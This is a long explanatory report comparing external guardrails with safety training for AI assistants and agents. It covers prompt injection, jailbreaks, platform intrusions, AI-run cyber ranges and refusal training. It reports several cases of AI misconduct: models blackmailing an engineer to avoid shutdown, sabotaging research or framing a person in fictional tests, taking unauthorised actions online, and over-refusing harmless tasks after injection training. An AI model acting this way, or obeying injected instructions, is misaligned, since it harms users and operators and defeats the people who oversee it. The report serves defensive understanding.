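# Guardrails for AI platforms and agents: how they work and how they compare with safety training

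## Models, platforms, agents and the places a defence can sit

A guardrail is a check that runs outside an AI model. It can stop or alter what goes into the model, what comes out, and what the model does through other software. The companies that build models also train them to decline harmful requests and follow the developer's rules, which is called safety training. Many public assistants now have both, and it is hard to tell from the outside which one acted because either can lead to the same polite refusal.

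The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The models that matter most here are large language models, which take in text and produce text. On its own, a large language model cannot look up an order, send an email or keep a record of who is using it. The AI platform adds these functions. It is the software and services around the model: interfaces, prompts, stored data, tools, credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), logs and accounts.

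### One request from start to finish

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a support assistant with a standard design on its website, and a customer asks for a refund because a table arrived with a cracked leg.

The message first reaches the application, the ordinary program behind the chat window. Stopping a request here takes the least computation, because the main model hasn't received it yet. Checks at this point are called input guardrails, and they can screen for things other than harm. In sample code from OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, a second model checks whether each message to a support assistant is maths homework, and the program halts if it is. The guide also lets developers run the check alongside the main model, which saves time but wastes the main model's work if the check blocks the message.

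The application now assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to answer questions about orders, be brief and give no legal advice. The model usually follows these instructions, but no separate program enforces them, so the system prompt is not a guardrail, though people sometimes mistake it for one. Next the application adds documents it has retrieved, here the refund policy and perhaps the product page with its customer reviews. A check can sit here too and drop suspect documents before they reach the model, which is worth doing because strangers wrote the reviews.

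Then the model runs. Safety training takes effect only at this step, because it works by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Outside software can also monitor this step. Bengio and colleagues include the model's internal computations and its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) among the points a deployer can monitor.

Before replying, the model may output a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to carry out. Here, it contains the name of a refund tool, an order number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers using its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". Usually, the application reads the request, performs the operation and sends the result back as new input. Between request and execution is arguably the best place on the whole path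 for a guardrail, because the proposed action can be inspected before anything happens. A simple rule can compare the amount with a limit and the order number with the customer's account. For riskier actions, the application can wait for a person's decision. In OpenAI's scheme, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then resumes from the same state once somebody has approved or rejected the action.

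After the refund tool returns its result, the model produces either another tool call or the final reply. An agent is a model that works in this loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reading the results. It may repeat the loop many times for a single request, and each pass brings new text and a new action to check.

For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers. The tool has usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response, so the furniture retailer cannot add its own check before the tool runs.

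Last, the reply passes through an output guardrail, which can block it or remove details such as another customer's phone number, and the application writes the exchange to a log. Checking the log happens too late to stop this reply, but it can reveal patterns that no single message would show, such as one account sending variants of the same odd request all night.

Vendors divide this path in slightly different ways. The table compares OpenAI's guide with Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which describes the company's NeMo Guardrails library.

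| Point on the path | OpenAI | Microsoft | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Input guardrail | User input | Input rail |
| Retrieved documents | No separate point | No separate point | Retrieval rail |
| Course of the conversation | No separate point | No separate point | Dialog rail |
| Tool call | Tool guardrail or human approval | Tool call (preview, agents only) | Execution rail |
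| Tool result | Tool guardrail | Tool response (preview, agents only) | Execution rail |
| Reply | Output guardrail | Output | Output rail |

*MAS-Guard* (2026), a research design for guarding agents, also places a defence at the point where somebody registers a new tool with the agent. The model reads the tool's name and description, and attackers can hide instructions in them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its catalogue of attacks.

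A guardrail can only check traffic that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) counts 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and a gateway in front of the tools covers only some of them. For example, code the agent has started can open a network connection directly. Settings also leave gaps. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. In Microsoft's service, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the one on the underlying model, so strict settings on the model give no protection once someone assigns the agent looser ones.

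### What counts as a guardrail

Writers use the word "guardrail" loosely. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer from IBM, apply it to cleaned training data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), filters in the application, and access controls and encryption in the infrastructure. They also call company governance a "zeroth" guardrail over all of these. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) defines the term about as broadly, to include "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries". This usage is fine as management language, but if fine-tuning is a guardrail, then safety training is one too, and it makes no sense to ask which protects better.

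*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes research that trains the underlying model to be safe from research on runtime guardrails built around it. Bengio and colleagues draw much the same distinction, between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" during development and external safeguards that monitor and control a system in use.

In this report, a guardrail is a check outside the model that can allow, block, change, redirect or flag an input, an output or an action. It might redirect a risky request to a less capable model, for example. A check that only flags content is still a guardrail, and Microsoft lets operators set a model's guardrail to annotate content without blocking it. Safety training means training the model itself to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

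This definition is broader than that of Toyoda and colleagues, who use "guardrails" mainly for text screening and put gateways, monitoring and access control in separate categories. Here, a gateway that inspects each tool call and can refuse it counts as a guardrail, whatever its maker calls it. So does a person who approves refunds, although OpenAI treats human review as a separate control. Access rights are different because they limit what the assistant can do without evaluating each action. If the retailer never gives its assistant a refund tool, the assistant cannot issue refunds. The distinction is less clear when a system grants permissions one action at a time, but it holds for most purposes.

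Many guardrails are themselves AI models. A classifier, for example, is a model that gives a text or an action a label, such as "harmful", or a score, such as 0.93. *MAS-Guard* runs its checks on a version of Google's Gemma, separate from whichever model does the agent's work. Training the checking model doesn't change the model it protects, so the check is a guardrail rather than safety training. The furniture retailer can therefore add or replace a guardrail in an afternoon, but only someone able to retrain the protected model can change its safety training.

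### Three threats

Misuse is when a user deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues include scams, fraud and blackmail among the documented uses of AI. For example, a fraudster might ask an assistant to write messages made to look as if they came from a bank. The victim is a third party, and the platform may be working as designed. If the model refuses, the fraudster may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain.

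In the second threat, prompt injection, the user is innocent. An outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, for example, that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. The attacker needs no account on the platform and never talks to the assistant. Kim and colleagues call this attacker the most constrained of those they consider, and highly realistic.

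Kim and colleagues also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the attacker controls part of what the user submits, and this overlaps with jailbreaking. It is simpler to distinguish the two by who the attacker is. A jailbreak is an attack by the person using the model, while "prompt injection" from here on means an attack by whoever wrote the email, web page or document.

The third threat is an intruder who breaks into the software around the model. Little about this is specific to AI. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that agent systems share some risks with other software, including exploitable flaws in authentication. Kim and colleagues cite servers that exposed users' chats and credentials. If someone steals a support manager's password and downloads the furniture retailer's chat logs, neither the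 model's training to refuse nor a filter on its replies would stop them, because they never send the model a message.

These threats can overlap, since an intruder with enough access can plant instructions in the agent's memory. They still need separate treatment, because a defence that works very well against one can be irrelevant to another. Safety training applies most directly to misuse. It can also help a model resist injected instructions, but it doesn't prevent an intruder from logging in with a stolen password.

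### Two ways for a guardrail to be wrong

A guardrail can stop something harmless or let something harmful through. The example below gives a filter's results on 1,000 requests, 20 of which are harmful. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
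| All requests | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a guardrail blocks or flags, which here is 49 out of 980, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, which here is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

How good a filter looks depends on the denominator. A vendor could truthfully advertise that only 5 requests in 1,000, or 0.5%, were harmful ones that got past the filter, even though the same filter missed 25% of the harmful requests. The false positive rate can also mislead. The filter blocked only 5% of harmless requests, but these made up 49 of the 64 requests it blocked, about three in four, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in this example.

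Many classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the guardrail acts. As Krantz and Jonker note, a lower threshold catches more problems but may flag too much safe content, while a higher one reduces false alarms but may miss real risks. In the example, a lower threshold might block 18 of the 20 harmful requests along with 147 harmless ones. That would cut the false negative rate from 25% to 10% but triple the false positive rate to 15%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate while raising the other, whereas a better classifier can lower both.

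Both rates also depend on who sends the requests. A filter that misses a quarter of the harmful messages in ordinary traffic may miss far more from someone who rewords each blocked request and tries again. Tests with deliberate attackers therefore often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal.

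## Why an AI platform needs security controls of its own

Every guardrail on the furniture retailer's assistant is software whose settings can be changed from some employee's account. Anyone who takes over that account can raise the refund limit or switch off the filter, even if the filter did well in last month's test. They can also change the system prompt and the list of tools the assistant may use. Guardrails therefore depend on whether the company controls who can get into the platform and what they can change there.

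### What an intruder can take or change

An attacker who breaches an AI platform can do more harm by changing data than by copying it, because some of the stored data determines how the assistant behaves.

| What the platform holds | What an intruder gains by copying it | What an intruder gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Entry to the order system, email and whatever else the assistant can open | A way back in later |
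| Conversations and logs | Customers' names, addresses and complaints | A record with no trace of the intrusion |
| Stored memory | What the agent has learned about its users | False facts or planted instructions that the agent acts on in later sessions |
| System prompt | The operator's rules, and hints about what they leave out | New rules for every conversation |
| Model weights | A private copy of the model | A hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off |
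| Guardrail settings | Knowledge of what the checks ignore | An assistant with no working checks |

The retailer would normally hold everything here except the weights (the model's parameters). The model's developer holds those, unless the retailer runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone who steals a developer's weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer's guardrails. Kim and colleagues class someone who tampers with an agent's memory or model as an internal adversary. They consider such attacks the most severe but less practical, because they require the most access.

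Editing the system prompt takes much less skill than tampering with a model. Suppose the retailer's prompt tells the assistant never to discuss one customer's order with another, and an intruder deletes that line. No program code has changed, so a scan for malicious software would probably find nothing, and customers see the same chat window. The model would probably still refuse to write a message posing as a bank, because its safety training still applies. But the developer trained the model without knowing the retailer's rules, and the model cannot detect that one is missing.

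Guardrail settings are exposed in the same way. Microsoft's option to annotate content without blocking it is useful for testing a new filter, but an intruder could also select it. Harmful replies would then go out, even though the filter would still flag them in the log.

### What the model cannot check

A language model works from the text it receives, so it can't directly check who is talking to it or what the software around it is doing. This limits how well it can protect the platform. If a customer types "I am the store manager", the model gets the same evidence as it would if the manager had typed it. The application has a record of who logged in, but it can pass this to the model only as more text in an input that also contains the customer's claims and product reviews written by strangers.

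So the decisive check on a refund belongs in the refund tool. The tool can take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore any account name the model supplies. Then a customer who fools the model still can't reach anyone else's orders. Much of the work on containing injected instructions starts from the same idea.

A model is even less able to stop attacks that exploit faults in the surrounding software, since the intruder may never send it a message. Models can find such faults when asked to. Fortune (2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. But that work requires access to the code and someone to install the fixes, and the assistant that answers questions about cracked table legs has neither.

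### Security failures around AI systems

Mythos was also involved in two fairly simple security failures. Anthropic had released the model only to selected users. Before that release, Fortune reports, a security lapse had left details of the model in a publicly accessible database, which is how the magazine learned of it. The database lacked a very basic control, a restriction on who could read it.

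Then, in April 2026, people outside the approved group gained access to the model itself. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed this to a contractor and some guesswork, and complained that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". The platform seems to have lacked a technical check that each person reaching the model had permission to use it. Limiting a release to vetted users is a safeguard against misuse, and here it failed before the model received any request it could refuse.

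The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems has a fuller public record, though the two sides disagree about much of it. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents found a way in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

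Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights, but *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that the intrusion did expose some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to Anthropic's account in the *Washington Post*, cited in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Cathedral had first tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

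Chowdhary describes the test as part of an authorised programme under which outsiders may probe Anthropic's systems and report what they find. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules, did not disclose all of its testing and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and minimised its access to data.

Neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell exactly which control was missing. But software from outside suppliers had access to sensitive internal data, and a flaw in that software was enough to expose the data to a stranger. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding startup Cognition, considers such connections a huge problem for everyone, as Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports. If Anthropic's account is right, though, the separation between its business software and the systems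 that hold Claude's weights and users' chats worked.

Findings from November 2026 also involved weak connections between programs. Many AI assistants reach other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol. In controlled experiments, its researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services, and they identified ways that flaws in AI tools could expose private networks. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems, and their experiments don't show that criminals had used the flaws. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the others still had no fix. The missing controls here were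 reliable checks in the connecting software and prompt repairs. A company that connects such software to its assistant also takes on the software's flaws, however carefully the developer has trained the model.

An assistant can also leak data while everything around it works as designed. Kim and colleagues, whose review covers research and incidents up to October 2025, cite prompt injection attacks that reached private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and others that extracted sensitive information through malicious attachments and forwarded email. In such cases the assistant already has permission to open the private files, and it reads something that a stranger wrote. The missing control is a limit that stops an assistant that reads strangers' documents from also freely opening private files and sending their contents elsewhere.

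### A cheaper attacker

Breaking into a well-run company used to take skilled people, and their time limited how many companies they could attack. Anthropic argued in November 2025 that this limit was weakening. It wrote that AI agents could now do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers", including analysing targets, writing attack code and searching through stolen data (quoted in Smith, 2025). The statement described a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations. AI systems have also reached outside services without an attacker directing them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that models had done this during testing (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

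The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how quickly these skills are growing. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 it reported results on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

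By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it. The designers of The Last Ones had arranged its vulnerabilities into a chain for the model to follow, but they gave Zero Energy stronger security controls and planted no route in. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed, so a model had to find its own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it succeeded in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation.

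These results come with conditions, and not all of them should reassure someone who runs a platform.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released versions. This is a serious limitation, and also a reason to want good guardrails on powerful models. But a platform's owner can't count on every attacker using a model with safeguards. An attacker may get unauthorised access to a restricted model, as happened with Mythos, or download an open-weight one. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It found a smaller gap in later tests but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

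Nobody was defending the network either. A real company may have staff watching for strange logins and software that raises an alarm, and attackers who set it off can lose all their progress. Anthropic says its monitoring caught part of Cathedral's activity, but the range had nothing comparable. A setup error also gave the models a head start. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence of how a model would fare against an alert security team. It does suggest that sound network design is no longer enough without monitoring.

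The price may matter more than the success rate. At $168 an attempt, an attacker can afford to target companies that would never have been worth a skilled team's time, probably including the furniture retailer. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which AISI consulted while building its harder ranges, responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

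### How much of this is new

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, comes close to saying that "AI platform security" is ordinary software security under a new name. He argues that the incidents in which models under test broke into real systems were mainly failures of containment, and that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Sophos sells conventional security products, so it has an interest in this view, but the cases above mostly support him. A security engineer in 2005 would have been familiar with an open database, weak access control, a flaw in a supplier's program and slow repairs. A company that hasn't dealt with these problems should probably do so before it buys a prompt filter.

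But the old methods rely on assumptions that don't hold for agents. Kim and colleagues point out that programmers mostly fix the sequence of operations in traditional software in advance, whereas an agent can choose its next step based on what it has just read. A reviewer can read a conventional refund program and list what it might do, but the list for an agent with a refund tool, an email tool and a memory depends on every text that might reach it.

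The NCSC made a similar point about prompt injection in a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The NCSC therefore warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It advised designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage with controls outside the model.

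Official lists of risks also mix old and new. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of web application risks, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Several entries are familiar from conventional software security, such as identity and privilege abuse, supply chain weaknesses and unexpected code execution. Others apply only to agents, including goal hijacking and memory poisoning.

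NIST has mostly built on its existing work. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for uses such as generative assistants and agents. Its request for information on agent systems focuses on the risks that arise when a model's output directs other programs. Combining general controls with AI-specific ones seems sensible. The retailer still needs passwords, patches and backups, and it also needs to protect its prompts, agent memory and guardrail settings from attackers who would want to edit them.

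How much an operator needs beyond the ordinary controls depends on the agent's design. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions, including how far an agent relies on outside data, what sensitive data it can reach, which tools it has and whether it remembers anything between sessions. More flexibility on any of these generally gives an attacker more opportunities. A retailer's support assistant that answers from a fixed refund policy and has no tools exposes little more to attack than an ordinary web page does. Letting it read product reviews, issue refunds and remember customers would increase its flexibility on several dimensions, and the retailer could reduce that flexibility by removing a feature.

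Research on the newer problems is lopsided. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of agents. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 3.9 to 1. About two thirds of the 85 dealt with what goes into an agent, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. Only four (4.7%) dealt with weaknesses in what an agent does, such as misuse of tools or escape from a sandbox (a closed environment for running code safely). Hossain and colleagues think this imbalance doesn't match the real risks. It may be smaller than it looks, because their search required terms specific to AI agents and so would have missed papers on confining untrusted programs in general, even those whose methods work just as well on agents.

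## How safety training teaches a model to refuse

Platform controls don't change the model, so whether it will write a fraudster's fake bank message depends on its training. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. It has learned from many scam messages and will write another if one seems likely to come next. Safety training comes later, mostly during the further training that turns the base model into an assistant.

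### Examples, scores and a written policy

The simplest step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples. Developers collect conversations in which the assistant gives the reply they want, including refusals, and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more likely. The examples need to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a bank's fraud team asking what scam messages look like, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse anything related to a harmful topic.

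Developers can't write an example for every request, so they also train the model on judgements of its own replies. Typically, raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the raters' choices. During reinforcement learning, the original model then produces many replies, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

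The raters, whether people or AI models, need a standard, and several developers have written one. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In an early form of this method, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies using written principles, and AI ratings replaced human ones for harmlessness. A written policy still leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) says that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of daily conversations.

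Training works less well when its examples are scored poorly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that selecting examples of ethical behaviour with a preference model worked worse than simply checking whether the assistant had misbehaved. They think the preference model, like the Claude model of the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations.

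Models that write out a chain of thought can also learn to reason about the policy before they answer. OpenAI described one way to train this, called deliberative alignment, in 2024. The developer puts the relevant policy text in the model's input and collects answers whose reasoning applies it correctly. The developer then removes the policy text from these examples and trains the model on them, so it learns to recall the rules without being given them. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, with a grading model that has the policy text. Given the fraudster's request, the trained model might reason that the policy forbids impersonating a bank but allows explaining how such scams work.

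### Ranking instructions

Developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. In the "instruction hierarchy" that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, system prompts outrank user messages, which outrank retrieved documents and tool results.

Some training examples contain conflicting instructions. A product review might include an order to issue a refund, and the developer rewards the reply the model would have given if the order had not been there. Other examples contain acceptable lower-ranked instructions, such as a customer asking for an answer in Spanish. Without these examples, the model might learn to ignore everyone except the operator.

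Safety training makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it, and researchers disagree about what the model learns. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that models trained to resist prompt injection mostly learn what an attack tends to look like. They draw on earlier experiments in which a single word associated with attacks raised the rate of false refusals by up to 50%. Models with this training failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the same kind of model without it. The training also made some attacks more successful. When injected requests lacked the expected warning signs, one trained model carried out an account deletion 78% of the time, while the version without this training refused.

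These results come from models that researchers fine-tuned specifically against injection, so they may be weak evidence about models whose developers mix instruction ranking into much broader training. They do show that extra safety training can make a model less safe, and a developer who tests only on familiar attacks would not find this out.

### What the user sees

All of these steps change the weights. The finished model contains no list of banned topics that an engineer could edit, though researchers can sometimes find where a refusal comes from. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary findings, researchers gave an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced most of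 the drop to a single internal feature associated with refusal, and accuracy rose to 93% when they counteracted that feature.

The user in that experiment would have seen a wrong answer and no sign that the model was withholding anything. More often, a model declines openly, in its own words, and sometimes gives a reason.

For years developers mostly trained models to either comply or refuse. That works badly when an answer has both good and bad uses. Someone who asks how bank scams persuade people to hand over their passwords may be a fraudster or the daughter of a recent victim. A flat refusal doesn't help the daughter, but full compliance may give the fraudster a script.

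In 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that grades the model's reply rather than the user's request. Replies with harmful details score lower, and the penalty increases with the severity of the harm. Among safe replies, the more helpful ones score higher. The model can therefore score well by explaining the warning signs of a scam and what to do after falling for one, while leaving out a ready-to-send scam message. The model still has to judge which details would help an attacker, and a legitimate fraud researcher may get less than they need.

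Li and Zhao similarly criticize refusal in agents, arguing that it blocks the whole action even though the safe course is usually to do the task within limits. If a customer asks the furniture retailer's assistant to "sort out my refund", the assistant should refund the cracked table and leave the rest of the order history alone.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge it withholds. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing hazardous material from the training data. This filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further and weaken its refusals. As Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a developer also can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

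The Chinese developer Moonshot tried data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training texts and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It wanted to keep the model's general programming skills. Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

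| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material kept | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that a model trained heavily on code can probably work out how to exploit a flaw, as good programmers often can. Another likely reason is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so filtering the new material would have left K3's existing knowledge in place.

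Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of what open models can do in cyberattacks. Measured against DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, it succeeded, because K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that model without the cuts and scored lower with them. As protection against misuse, though, a fall from 90.5% to 81% seems small. It also affects all users equally, including people who use the model to find flaws in their own software. Researchers at Anthropic have studied an alternative that would keep hazardous knowledge in separate modules of a model, which the developer could switch on for some users and off for others.

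### How far the training carries over

Developers can train a model on only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet, so good behaviour in one setting needs to carry over to others. In fictional tests, models from Anthropic's 2025 Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

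Their experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team trained versions of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then placed each version in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These tests are useful here because the researchers varied how closely the training resembled the test. However, they measure a model's own misconduct, and a model that does well on them could still help a fraudster.

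| Training examples | Approximate size (tokens, or pieces of text) | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| AI behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the above | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

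The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very like the test, barely helped. Replies that explained the reasons worked far better. The advice examples worked just as well with a fraction of the text, even though they were ordinary conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. Claude drafted each reply in these examples and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, so that step accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

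The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without a matching improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. A large, well-made set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they added descriptions of unneeded tools to training chats that contained harmful requests, and varied the system prompts. Scores on the misconduct tests then improved faster, which suggests that variety helps even when the added material is irrelevant to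 the request.

OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness led to broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

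Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, the wider effort to give a model good values and conduct, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which showed that carefully chosen training can generalise but the obvious kind often doesn't. Events over the summer also support Lindsey's view. Anthropic had used its improved methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, for which the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents partly to weak operational security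 and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Limits that better training won't remove

Even a model with excellent judgement can base its decisions only on the conversation it receives. If a fraudster splits a job across several accounts, each conversation may contain only ordinary requests. The model also cannot confirm a customer's claim to be the store manager.

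Li and Zhao extend this point to permissions. They argue that a model can learn to recognise harmful text because the text is harmful whoever asked for it. The safety of an action, however, depends on whether the user granted the authority it uses, and that grant isn't in the text the model reads. Tests that count only refusals miss this problem, because they give the same score to an agent that completes a task with access to a single folder and one that uses access to the whole account.

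They go too far in concluding from this that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. An operator can write at least some limits into the system prompt, and a model can learn to respect them. But the model cannot check whether those limits are genuine or up to date.

Mistakes in trained behaviour are also slow to fix, because the developer has to prepare new examples, train again and check that nothing else got worse. Automation may speed this up. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude independently trained fixes for ten kinds of failure, and each fix improved results on the target tests without reducing the model's abilities. The fixes may not hold in unfamiliar situations, though, given what happened to Sonnet 4.5. If the model is open-weight, uncorrected copies also stay in circulation.

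Despite these limits, safety training lets a model use its full understanding of language in each decision. The question "how do I get into this account?" means something different when a customer has described an ex-partner's phone than when they have described a forgotten password. A capable model can use the whole earlier conversation to tell the difference, and can then adjust its answer instead of merely blocking it.

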